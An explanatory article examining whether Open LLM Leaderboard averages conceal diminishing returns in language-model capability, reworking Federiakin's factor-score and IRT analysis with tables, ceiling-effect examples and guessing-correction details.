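# Do leaderboard averages hide diminishing returns in language-model capability?

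## Leaderboard averages, factor scores and diminishing returns

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and developers compare them using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on several benchmarks. One of the most widely used was the Open LLM Leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models. Each of the leaderboard's two versions ranked models by the plain average of their scores on six benchmarks.

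People use these tables to choose a model, but they also use them to judge how fast the field is moving, which is harder to justify than it looks. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, Federiakin (2025) applied psychometrics, the statistics of tests and questionnaires, to the Hugging Face scores and concluded that the averages hide a slowdown that appears in estimates of underlying ability. Testing that conclusion requires being clear about what the averages and the ability estimates measure, and what "slowdown" means.

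### What a plain average takes for granted

A leaderboard average is the unweighted mean of a model's benchmark scores. Every benchmark counts equally, mostly for lack of a better way to weight them. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, quote the makers of SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of ten language-understanding tasks, who said they weighted the tasks equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for doing otherwise. But one task had 146 test examples and another had 10,000, so one example in the small task affected the overall score about as much as 70 in the large one.

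The effect of equal weights also depends on how questions are divided into benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates abilities from benchmark-level scores, notes that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight in the fit, even though the questions are the same. Splitting one of six benchmarks in two also raises its share of a plain average, from 1/6 (17%) to 2/7 (29%).

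Averaging also treats its components as interchangeable, so a correct answer to an easy question adds as much as a correct answer to a hard one. This is Federiakin's main complaint. The problem arises within a single benchmark as well as across several. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, give the example of a biology test that draws most of its questions from one subfield, so that a model that knows only that subfield appears to be good at biology. They sorted the questions of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into clusters and measured how evenly 36 models performed across them. When they trimmed the over-represented clusters, accuracy changed substantially on uneven benchmarks, such as the medical benchmark PubMedQA, and stayed fairly stable on more even ones, such as BoolQ.

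Leaderboard averages treat a percentage point as worth the same everywhere on the scale, and this is the assumption that matters most when judging whether progress has slowed. An average gives equal credit for a rise from 50% to 55% and a rise from 94% to 99%, even though the first removes a tenth of the model's errors and the second removes five-sixths.

Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, reject the argument that adding up scores commits a researcher to a model in which every item reflects ability equally well. They also note that totals are easy to compare across studies that compute them in the same way, whereas statistically estimated weights depend on the sample. Similarly, a language model's leaderboard average doesn't change when other models are added, but its estimated ability can change when someone refits the statistical model.

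### Latent ability, factor scores and the IRT curve

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychometricians describe this pattern with a latent ability, an unobserved quantity that they infer from many scores and assume to explain why the scores rise and fall together. Factor analysis is the statistical method for estimating it from continuous scores such as percentages. With a single ability, the model for one language model's score on one benchmark is

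x = μ + λθ + ε

Here x is the score, μ is the mean score on that benchmark across all models, and θ (theta) is the language model's ability. The loading λ (lambda) is how many points the score rises, on average, for each unit of ability. The residual ε (epsilon) is the part of the score that ability doesn't explain, such as a particular strength in arithmetic or noise. Its variance across models, ψ (psi), is the benchmark's residual variance. A single ability that affects scores on every benchmark in a set is called the general factor.

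Ability (θ) has no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually fix its mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1. One unit of θ is therefore one standard deviation among whichever models were in the data.

A factor score is the estimate of one model's θ. In the one-factor case, with residuals that do not correlate across benchmarks, the formula that Federiakin uses reduces to

θ̂ = Σ(λ/ψ)(x − μ) / (1 + Σλ²/ψ)

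where Σ means "sum over the benchmarks". The denominator is the same for every model, so what distinguishes a factor score from an average is the weight λ/ψ. Benchmarks that track ability closely count for more. Suppose that two benchmarks have scores rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6. Their residual variances are then 0.19 and 0.64, and the first gets about five times the weight of the second. A model one standard deviation above the mean on the first benchmark and at the mean on the second has a lower average than a model with the reverse profile and a lead of 1.5. It has the higher factor score all the same.

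But the formula is still a weighted sum, as Widaman and Revelle point out in arguing against the idea that factor scores are different in kind from totals. If the x's are percentages, the factor score is a reweighted average of percentages, and it has any problems they have near 100%.

Item response theory (IRT) tackles that trouble by starting from single questions and using a curve where factor analysis uses a straight line. In the two-parameter version, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fit to language models, the probability of a correct answer is

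p = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the probability that a model of ability θ answers correctly, and exp is the exponential function. The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of success is one half. The discrimination a, or slope, measures how sharply the chance rises around that point. Hofmann and colleagues found that many questions with low discrimination were mislabelled, which is a good reason to give them less weight. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success, to account for lucky guesses.

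The same curve becomes a straight line if p, which lies between 0 and 1, is replaced by its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no bounds. With a = 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, whatever the model's starting ability. This is why users of IRT often treat θ as an interval scale, on which equal numerical differences represent equal differences in ability. But that equality comes from the choice of curve, not directly from the data.

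### Diminishing returns to what, and on which scale?

In economics, an input has diminishing returns when equal additions of it, with other inputs held fixed, increase output by less and less. For language models, the input might be parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), compute (the arithmetic operations used in training), training steps or calendar time. The term is ambiguous unless the input is specified, because the same models can show diminishing returns to one input and not to another.

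Suppose a score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 yields about 1.1 points per added unit, while going from 10 to 100 yields about 0.11. The return per unit falls by 90%, but a graph with a logarithmic compute axis still shows a straight line. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) makes this point about the charts OpenAI published with its o1 model, in which accuracy on competition mathematics climbs steadily against the logarithm of compute. According to the essay, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before it.

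None of that implies slower progress per year. The same essay cites estimates that training compute was growing fourfold each year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three, which together is like having twelve times the compute each year. At 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the score would rise by 10.8 points a year for as long as that growth lasts, and a plot of score against date would show no slowdown.

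*Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a very short blog note, uses the phrase more loosely, to mean performing worse than the known scaling laws predict. These laws are power-law curves that researchers have fitted to past training runs. A model that falls exactly on such a curve would show steeply diminishing returns in the economist's sense but none in this looser sense.

Whether returns appear to diminish depends just as much on the output scale. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task, its chance of finishing H steps is p raised to the power H. The length at which it succeeds half the time is therefore H = ln 0.5 / ln p. That is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. The last improvement adds only 0.9 percentage points to accuracy per step, but more than 600 steps to the task length. *The Illusion of Diminishing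 Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that shrinking gains on short questions can accompany rapid growth in the length of task a model can finish. The formula is an idealisation, and the paper's own experiments depart from it. Real models do not keep a constant accuracy over long tasks, and they may correct their own mistakes.

### An example with three benchmarks

Suppose three benchmarks have questions that follow the IRT curve with slope a = 1 and no chance of a correct guess. The easy benchmark has difficulty −2, the middle one 0 and the hard one 2. Each model in a series is exactly one unit of ability better than the last.

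| Ability | Easy (%) | Middle (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) | Gain in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 11.9 | 50.0 | |
| 1 | 95.3 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 65.1 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 13.7 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 95.3 | 73.1 | 89.2 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 88.1 | 95.3 | 6.1 |

(The gains are calculated from unrounded averages.) Ability doesn't slow down, but a reader of the leaderboard would see a clear slowdown, because by the end the average is gaining less than half of what it gained at the start. By then there are essentially no points left to gain on the easy benchmark and few on the middle one. This is the ceiling effect, the shrinking of score differences as models approach the maximum of a test. The average rises by about 15 points per unit of ability at ability 0, and by about 4 at ability 4.

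Next take a weaker series of models, whose ability really does grow by less each time.

| Ability | Step in ability | Easy (%) | Middle (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) | Gain in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | | 11.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4.7 | |
| −2.5 | 1.5 | 37.8 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 15.5 | 10.8 |
| −1.3 | 1.2 | 66.8 | 21.4 | 3.6 | 30.6 | 15.1 |
| −0.3 | 1.0 | 84.6 | 42.6 | 9.1 | 45.4 | 14.8 |

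The steps in ability shrink by a third, while the gains in the average score grow and then stay roughly the same. These models are moving from the flat bottom of the curve, where almost every question is too hard for them, to the steep part, where a small increase in ability adds many points.

So an average can show a slowdown that isn't real or hide one that is, depending on how difficult the questions are relative to the models' ability. Federiakin's conclusion requires the average to hide a slowdown. But if the models score near the top of the benchmarks, the average would ordinarily be expected to exaggerate any slowdown.

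In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, meaning that the scores no longer reliably separate the best models. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the statistical noise in that gap. This differs slightly from measuring a ceiling effect, because they treat the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models bunched at 40% would also register as saturated. They call bunching away from the ceiling "stagnation", but acknowledge that it is hard to tell from saturation in practice.

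An IRT scale spreads out models whose scores are bunched near the maximum. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports a safety test on which 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 out of 1. Their estimated abilities ran from 1.19 to 6.06. That range probably includes real differences that the raw score compresses. But a model that scores 0.999 fails only one case in a thousand, and a question that is far too easy for a model gives very little information about its ability. In the two-parameter model, the information is a²p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half. For a model of ability 4 on the easy benchmark above, it is about 1% of that maximum. Large gaps at the top of an ability scale therefore tend to be the least certain.

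### Order, spacing and the curve against an input

The claim that averages hide diminishing returns combines three questions that need different evidence: whether a better scale would change the order of the models, whether it would change the relative size of the gaps between them, and whether it would change the shape of the curve that relates their scores to some input.

The plain average works fairly well for ranking. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024) draws on a mathematical result from 1988. If one ability drives the answers and more of it never lowers the chance of success on any question, then test takers with higher totals have higher ability on average. The questions can differ in difficulty and in how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. But everyone must take the same test, and the answers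 must be independent of one another once ability is given.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) compares averages with IRT on simulated data. In one simulation, 12 language models each took all eight tasks, and both the average and a fitted IRT model recovered the true order perfectly. In another, of security products, a third of the pairings between products and attacks were missing, and a weak product faced only easy attacks. The rank correlation with the true order fell to 0.81 for the average (1 would be identical) but stayed at 1.00 for IRT. Kang fitted the same IRT model that had generated the data, which strongly favoured IRT. The first simulation is the relevant one for leaderboards that run every model on every benchmark.

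Real data are messier, because models have particular strengths. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimated abilities for more than 3,000 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, one benchmark at a time. Accuracy and ability correlated at 0.99 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at 0.96 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Ranking by ability instead of accuracy moved 23% of the models on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag by more than ten places, though ten places is a small distance in a list this long. Some of the movement seems to be real. When the researchers split each benchmark at random into halves, ability rankings agreed better between the halves than accuracy rankings did, by a useful margin on one benchmark (0.98 against 0.94) and by almost nothing on HellaSwag.

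The choice of average can also reorder a leaderboard when the leaders are close. Shavrina and Malykh replaced the ordinary mean with the geometric and harmonic means, which give more weight to low scores. On GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, the human baseline rose from 16th place to first. The order did not change on two multilingual collections, where the gaps between systems were wider.

But a leaderboard can rank models correctly and still be useless for measuring the pace of progress, because diminishing returns concern the size of the gaps between models. In both tables above, the average ranks every model correctly. Sijtsma and colleagues note that the expected total score usually rises almost linearly with ability in the middle of the range but curves at the extremes. Averages may therefore space mid-range models tolerably well, but probably not the weakest or the strongest, and people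 look at the strongest when they ask whether progress is slowing. An average can also hide a gap entirely. Li and colleagues show two models that both have an accuracy of 0.833 on a benchmark of pronoun puzzles, but whose estimated abilities are 1.2 and 0.6 because one solved harder questions.

Showing diminishing returns requires plotting capability against an input, and a graph of factor scores against averages has no input on either axis. If the points bend, the two scales space the models differently, but the bend alone doesn't show which spacing is more accurate or whether any extra parameter or dollar added less capability than the one before. Plotting both scores against model size adds an input but doesn't isolate its effect, because small and large models also differ in other ways, including their training data and the year they were built.

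## The original claim and the first Open LLM Leaderboard

Federiakin first looked for the slowdown in version 1 of the leaderboard, using the scores of 3,792 models on its six benchmarks. The data date from November 2024, five months after that version closed. According to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, a team at the company had found it nearly impossible to reproduce other developers' published scores, so it decided to run every model through the same questions in the same order. The leaderboard drew more than two million visitors in ten months.

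Of the six benchmarks, ARC consists of grade-school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and in WinoGrande it picks which of two people or things a sentence refers to. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. These five are multiple-choice, so a model can gain points by guessing. GSM8K consists of mathematics problems for which the model must write out an answer. Federiakin describes all the questions as multiple-choice, which is wrong for GSM8K. In Hugging Face's published results, the lowest score is 47.2% on WinoGrande and 0% on GSM8K.

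GSM8K was also a late addition. In *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, Hugging Face employee clefourrier (2023) explained that the original four benchmarks tested mostly knowledge and some reasoning. The staff wanted to tell developers more about what their models could do, so they added three benchmarks, including WinoGrande and GSM8K, and re-ran more than 2,000 models.

### One factor and a poor fit

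At first sight, the version 1 data fit a model with a single general ability. The standardised loadings, which are the correlations between each benchmark and that ability, were 0.997 for ARC, 0.957 for WinoGrande, 0.932 for HellaSwag and 0.918 for MMLU. GSM8K (0.740) and TruthfulQA (0.652) had lower loadings but were still clearly related to the other benchmarks.

The model nevertheless fits poorly. Its RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) was 0.304, and Federiakin treats values below 0.05 as good and values of 0.08 or more as poor. The RMSEA measures how far the correlations in the data depart from those the model implies, adjusted for the model's complexity. Two other indices were barely acceptable, so the single factor probably reproduces most of the correlations roughly but misses a few badly.

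Federiakin then tried to repair the model in steps. Each step added a residual covariance, which allows two benchmarks to share something beyond general ability, for the pair expected to improve the fit most. The first pair was HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, with a residual correlation of −0.56. Models that did better on HellaSwag than their general ability predicted tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, perhaps because common sense sometimes conflicts with factual accuracy. The second pair was MMLU and GSM8K, at 0.40, which makes sense because MMLU includes mathematics and science questions. These two changes lowered the RMSEA to 0.209, still far above the limit.

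The third revision linked ARC with WinoGrande, but the software returned a negative residual variance for ARC. A variance can't be negative because it is an average of squares, so Federiakin went back to the second revision.

This wasn't a quirk of one analysis. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, fitted a single factor to the scores of 4,170 models on the same six benchmarks. Their RMSEA was 0.308 and their standardised loading for ARC was 1.001, which also implies a slightly negative residual variance. They still preferred one factor to two, because the second explained only another 4.3% of the variance on top of 79.3%. They also warn that the models aren't independent of one another. Most people who submitted to the leaderboard submitted several models, and many models are fine-tuned versions of others, so thousands of entries amount to far fewer separate cases. (The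 leaderboard has remained a popular dataset for this kind of work: Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied a related factor analysis to more than 4,000 of its models.)

### The bend and what Federiakin concluded from it

Federiakin plotted each model's factor score against its leaderboard average, drew a smooth trend line through the points, and described the result as "a slight inverted U-shaped dependency". Federiakin then explained that as averages rise, factor scores rise more and more slowly, especially among the most able models. "Concave" would have been a better word for this, because an inverted U, taken literally, would mean that beyond some point, models with higher averages have less ability.

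Federiakin inferred from this bend that the slowdown in scaling is more evident in factor scores and that averages tend to obscure it. But neither axis of the plot shows an input such as model size, so the inference has to rely on two other plots, which show the averages and the factor scores against the number of parameters.

Improvement slows with size in both plots. Federiakin doesn't say that the flattening is sharper in the factor scores, so for version 1 the plots give no clear sign that the average hides diminishing returns. They are also hard to read at the right-hand end, where a few very large models with unexpectedly low scores pull the trend line down and the standard errors become wide. Size is a poor predictor of scores among smaller models too. In Hugging Face's results, fialka-13B-v3, listed at 12 billion parameters, averages 34.6, while Halu-8B-Llama3-v0.3, listed at 8 billion,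 averages 70.4, though the two also differ in architecture.

The paper is more cautious in its conclusion than in its discussion of the plots. In the conclusion, Federiakin suggests that scaling may have been approaching its limits, but also that weak and strong models may have learned different things, or that the benchmarks may measure best in the middle of the range. Federiakin also concedes that the version 1 factor scores come from a statistical model that fits badly, and therefore turns to version 2, where the bend appeared only after a correction for guessing.

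### The reports of a slowdown in late 2024

When Federiakin was writing, the press was reporting that gains from scaling were slowing, and the paper cites a Reuters story as evidence. That story, Hu and Tong's *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (2024), quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling. He said that results from scaling up pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of unlabelled text, had plateaued. Three people with inside knowledge told the reporters that major labs had met delays and disappointing results in trying to beat GPT-4, which was then nearly two years old. Data and electricity were also running short.

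Other accounts were similar. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, relayed reports that OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, code-named Orion, was not reliably better than GPT-4. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late. It reported one theory that the labs had used up the easily available good data and that AI-generated data had not yet made up for the shortage. Another theory was that language models alone would never lead to superintelligence.

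Hu and Tong also wrote that the labs were responding by turning to test-time compute, which means letting a model do more work while it answers a question, for example by generating several possible answers and choosing the best. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had improved it as much as making it 100,000 times bigger and training it for 100,000 times longer.

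Progress did not stop over the next two years. The leading models of late 2026 often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have largely solved many benchmarks that were hard in 2025. Sutskever may still have been right about pre-training, since by then the labs were also working on other methods. Even Federiakin, writing just after OpenAI announced o3, took the model as a sign that performance could still improve significantly, and expected improvements to come more from better designs than from more parameters.

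The news reports and the leaderboard data are about different models. The reports concern a few expensive, closely guarded training runs at the frontier. Version 1 covers freely downloadable models, most of them small and many adapted by hobbyists from other people's work. A bend in the Version 1 scores therefore could not have come from a plateau at the frontier and is not evidence of one.

### What goes into the factor score

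Federiakin published each benchmark's loading and residual variance, and the ratio of the two determines the benchmark's weight in the factor score. The last two columns below are calculated from the published table for the initial model and do not appear in the paper.

| Benchmark | Loading | Residual variance | Share of weight per percentage point (%) | Rise in factor score from 10 more points |
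|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 13.93 | 1.02 | 86.4 | 0.632 |
| WinoGrande | 9.23 | 7.76 | 7.5 | 0.055 |
| HellaSwag | 15.24 | 35.19 | 2.7 | 0.020 |
| MMLU | 14.89 | 41.09 | 2.3 | 0.017 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.45 | 56.32 | 0.7 | 0.005 |
| GSM8K | 18.86 | 293.76 | 0.4 | 0.003 |

ARC gets about 86% of the weight in the factor score, and GSM8K gets 0.4%. If a model improves by 60 points on GSM8K, going from failing most school mathematics problems to solving most of them, its leaderboard average rises by 10 points and its factor score by about 0.02 standard deviations. If it improves by 10 points on ARC instead, its average rises by 1.7 points and its factor score by 0.63 standard deviations.

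The imbalance remains when the weights are recalculated per standard deviation of each benchmark, which gives ARC a share of 88%. This recalculation accounts for GSM8K scores being much more spread out than ARC scores, which makes a percentage point on GSM8K a smaller step relative to the differences between models. The choice between the initial and revised models also makes little difference. In the revised model, which includes the two residual covariances, ARC has about 79% of the weight and GSM8K only 0.1%.

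ARC's exact share of the weight is less certain than the table suggests, because it depends on ARC's tiny residual variance, which is estimated at 1.02 with a standard error of 0.74. At the top of a rough 95% interval, the variance would be about 2.5, and ARC would still have 72% of the weight if nothing else changed. At the bottom, the variance would be negative, the same problem that stopped the third revision. As the variance approaches zero, the factor score becomes closer to the ARC score in different units.

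The plain average is also biased, but in the opposite direction. Each of the six benchmarks has a nominal weight of 17%, but benchmarks with more widely spread scores have more influence on which models rank highest. Under the fitted model, GSM8K accounts for about 27% of the variance in the average, more than any other benchmark, and ARC accounts for about 17%. Federiakin's plot therefore compares a scale on which GSM8K has the most influence with one on which it has very little.

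### Where the bend comes from

Converting scores to logits could also cause a bend, because it stretches differences near 0% and 100%, but Federiakin must have fitted the version 1 factor model to raw percentages. Although the methods section describes converting each proportion to a logit first, the model's intercepts, which are the mean scores, are 54.0 for ARC and 73.9 for HellaSwag. The logit of 54% is only 0.16.

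The factor score is therefore a weighted sum of the same six percentages as the average. If all six rose in step from weak models to strong ones, plotting the factor score against the average would give a straight line, whatever the weights. The line can bend only because the two measures weight the benchmarks differently and models gain on different benchmarks at different stages. Some rows from Hugging Face's published results show how this works. The factor scores are again calculated by applying the initial model's published estimates to all six of each model's scores.

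| Model | ARC (%) | GSM8K (%) | Average (%) | Factor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-1.4b-deduped-sharegpt | 34.3 | 0.8 | 35.1 | −1.44 |
| Llama2-7b-sharegpt4 | 55.7 | 2.7 | 51.1 | 0.10 |
| airochronos-33B | 64.2 | 13.6 | 58.7 | 0.72 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-32K | 64.4 | 0.0 | 60.7 | 0.78 |
| Halu-8B-Llama3-v0.3 | 64.2 | 72.7 | 70.4 | 0.74 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 65.8 | 73.2 | 73.5 | 0.89 |
| LHK_DPO_v1 | 74.7 | 67.6 | 77.4 | 1.48 |

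The first two models get almost nothing right on GSM8K, so the 16-point gap between their averages comes from the other benchmarks, including ARC. Their factor scores differ by about 1.5. From the second model to Halu-8B, the average rises by a further 19 points, but most of that comes from GSM8K, and the factor score rises by only about 0.6. The models have learned to do school mathematics, which adds almost nothing to the factor score, so a graph would appear to show a sharp slowdown in ability.

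Airochronos-33B and Halu-8B have almost the same ARC score, but one scores 59 points higher than the other on GSM8K. Their averages differ by nearly 12 points, while their factor scores differ by 0.03.

These hand-picked rows can't reproduce a trend line through 3,792 models, and the last row goes against the pattern. LHK_DPO_v1 beats Halu-8B by 7 points in average score and by about 0.7 in factor score, so the line between them is as steep as the one between the first two models. Its lead comes from ARC and TruthfulQA, and it does slightly worse on GSM8K. Whether the trend flattens at the top seems to depend a good deal on which kinds of models people submitted.

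A low weight on GSM8K has the advantage of limiting the effect of faulty results on that benchmark. Yi-1.5-34B-32K scores exactly 0 on GSM8K, while its sister model Yi-1.5-34B scores 73.2 and is almost identical on everything else. A model that gets 78% on MMLU can presumably solve some school mathematics problems, so the zero looks like a fault in the test run or in the format of the answers. It lowers the model's average by about 12 points but hardly changes the factor score, which is probably the better measure in this case.

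### Noise, or a separate skill?

Federiakin argues that factor scores are better than averages because they filter out the noise in individual benchmarks. But a benchmark's residual variance comes from specific skills as well as noise, and factor scoring gives a low weight to both.

The one-factor model leaves 45% of the variance in GSM8K scores unexplained, and most of that can't be random noise. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* reports a coefficient omega of 0.99 for a shortened version of GSM8K. Omega measures how consistently a set of questions ranks the test takers, and its maximum is 1. Nearly all of the 45% must therefore reflect something stable about the models, such as skill at arithmetic or at producing answers in the required format. Hugging Face's staff had hoped to get this sort of extra information when they added the benchmark.

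ARC's dominance is fragile too. Kipnis and colleagues ran a second factor analysis, replacing each benchmark's percentage score with an ability estimated by item response theory from a selection of its questions. WinoGrande and HellaSwag then had the highest loadings, at 0.965 and 0.963, and ARC fell to 0.932. Weights are very sensitive to loadings close to 1, so the same formula now gives ARC about 17% of the weight per standard deviation, down from 88% in Federiakin's model, while WinoGrande gets 33% and HellaSwag 31%. The benchmark that best represents "general ability" therefore depends on how the analyst scores the questions, even when the models and benchmarks are much the same.

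This matters much more for the size of the gaps between models than for their rough ranking. The factor score and the leaderboard average rank models similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.93 in both analyses by Kipnis and colleagues.

### Overlapping error bars

A second version of the plot, which Federiakin considers arguably more important than the first, shows each factor score with an error bar of one standard error on either side. Many of these bars overlap, which indicates that many models do not differ significantly in ability. A leaderboard that lists 3,792 models by average, without error bars, makes the differences between them look far more precise than they are.

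The published estimates imply a standard error of roughly 0.07 for every factor score, so two models have to be about 0.19 apart, or 3 points on ARC, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If abilities follow a bell curve, a model in the middle of the ranking has more than 500 others within that distance.

Even this is probably optimistic. The standard error is calculated as if the model's assumptions were true, including the very small residual variance for ARC. It is also the same for every model, because a linear factor model treats all levels of ability as equally easy to measure. Federiakin points out that an item response model would normally give larger errors for very weak and very strong models. The supposed slowdown should be clearest at the top of the ability range, so error bars of constant width may make the evidence for it look stronger than it is.

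### Totals or estimated weights

Psychologists have long disputed whether to add up the answers to a test or weight them with a factor model. McNeish and Wolf (2020) began the latest round with *Thinking twice about sum scores*. They noted that most psychologists add up or average the answers, and argued that doing so is itself a statistical model, which needs as much justification as any other. In their account, a plain total assumes that every item reflects the ability equally strongly and with equal amounts of noise. The leaderboard is far from meeting these assumptions, with loadings from 6 to 19 and residual variances from 1 to 294.

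Widaman and Revelle reject that account. They replied that researchers can estimate how reliable the total is even when the loadings differ, if a single ability underlies all the items. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom defended totals as a way of ranking people, but said researchers should first check that an item response model fits the data.

McNeish doubted that many would do so. *Practical implications of sum scores being psychometrics' greatest accomplishment* cites reviews of how psychologists use tests, one of which found evidence of validity for only 2% of 288 scales in health psychology. Sijtsma and colleagues accepted that this was a very good point. But the other two critics, Widaman and Revelle, complained in *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time* that McNeish had misrepresented several of their claims.

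Both camps consider it important to have evidence that one ability explains the scores, and version 1 of the leaderboard doesn't provide it. The factor model's poor fit undermines the factor scores at least as much as the averages, because the factor scores get their weights from that model. Anyone can at least see the weights used in the average and disagree with them.

McNeish and Wolf's demand for justification therefore also applies to the factor score, where it is hard to meet. By Federiakin's estimates, gaining 60 points on GSM8K raises the factor score less than gaining a third of a point on ARC. Few people who care about what language models can do would accept that weighting if they saw it.

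## Raw and guessing-corrected scores on the second Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face opened version 2 of the leaderboard in June 2024 with six new benchmarks. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives three reasons for dropping the old ones. First, models had caught up with the human baseline on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Second, some newer models seemed to have trained on the test questions or close copies of them, and some fine-tuning datasets included GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Third, some benchmarks had faults. MMLU contained wrong answers, and the GSM8K test cut off a model's output at a colon, which lowered the scores of many wordy models. The cutoff probably explains why Yi-1.5-34B-32K scored zero on GSM8K, because most of the models Hugging Face found with false zeros came from Yi's developer, 01-ai.

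The plateau in that title is largely a ceiling effect. Hugging Face wasn't arguing that models had stopped improving, and it chose tests with more room at the top:

- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) has 23 tasks, from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm, on which earlier models had not beaten people.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder MMLU with up to ten answer options instead of four.
- GPQA has graduate-level science questions that laypeople struggle with even when they can use Google.
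- MATH, as used here, has only the hardest level of a set of competition problems.
- MuSR has murder mysteries and other puzzles, each about 1,000 words long.
- IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as using a given word a certain number of times.

Scores fell sharply. The best model at the launch, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, averaged 43.02.

Version 2 lasted nine months. It had results for 4,576 models when it stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025 (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Its creators said it had become obsolete because its benchmarks didn't test the reasoning and agentic abilities that newer models were gaining. On 14 March, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several others. One disappointed user replied that it had only needed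 new test sets every few months.

### How the guessing correction works

Version 1 averaged raw scores, as a member of staff confirmed in reply to a question from Abulaphia, in *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?*. Version 2 adjusts them for guessing first. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the formula, which in percentages is

corrected score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

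Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing gives 25% on average. A raw score of 30% is 5 points above chance out of a possible 75, so the corrected score is 6.7%. Hugging Face sets any score below chance to 0. It leaves MATH and IFEval scores unchanged because models must write out their answers, and guessing almost never works.

BBH and MuSR combine tasks with different numbers of options, so Hugging Face corrects each task separately and then averages the results. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* lists 24 BBH subtasks, each with 2 to 19 options. The list splits some of the original tasks by difficulty and leaves others out. Chance scores average about 29% across the BBH subtasks and about 34% across the MuSR tasks.

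The correction changes how much each benchmark counts in the average. A raw point becomes 1.33 points on GPQA and 2 points on a two-option test. In Hugging Face's example, model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. The raw averages are 26 for A and 25 for B. The corrected averages are 2 for A and 5 for B, because neither model did much better than guessing on the two-option test.

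The chance score for MMLU-Pro is slightly wrong. The correction assumes ten options per question, but ekurtic pointed out in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense* that about 17% of the questions have between three and nine. The true chance score must lie between 10.2% and 14%. The error hardly matters for a strong model, but a model with a raw score of 12% gets a corrected score of 2.2% if chance is 10% and about 1.1% if chance is 11%.

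MATH had a worse problem because its grader required the final answer to be in a sentence with fixed wording and often marked correct answers wrong if they appeared in another form. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face used a better grader to re-score all 3,751 models then on the leaderboard. The average MATH score rose by 4.66 points. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and nearly tripled for DeepSeek models. Federiakin downloaded the data before the grader was fixed, so the analysis includes the faulty grades.

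### Two fits to the same 1,543 models

Federiakin fitted the one-factor model to 1,543 language models twice, using raw scores in Study 2a and guessing-corrected scores in Study 2b. Unlike in version 1, the scores really were converted to logits first. We can tell because the published means are all negative, and percentages can't be negative. In both studies, Federiakin again added residual covariances one at a time until the fit was acceptable.

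| | Study 2a (raw) | Study 2b (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| RMSEA of the initial model | 0.134 | 0.092 |
| Residual covariances added | 5 | 4 |
| RMSEA of the final model | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| Reliability | 0.579 | 0.789 |

Both final models fit far better than any model from version 1, but adding whichever covariance most improves the fit will make a model look somewhat better than it is.

When factor scores were plotted against leaderboard averages, the trend was "fairly linear" with raw scores. The bend from version 1 reappeared with corrected scores, as factor scores rose more slowly at higher averages.

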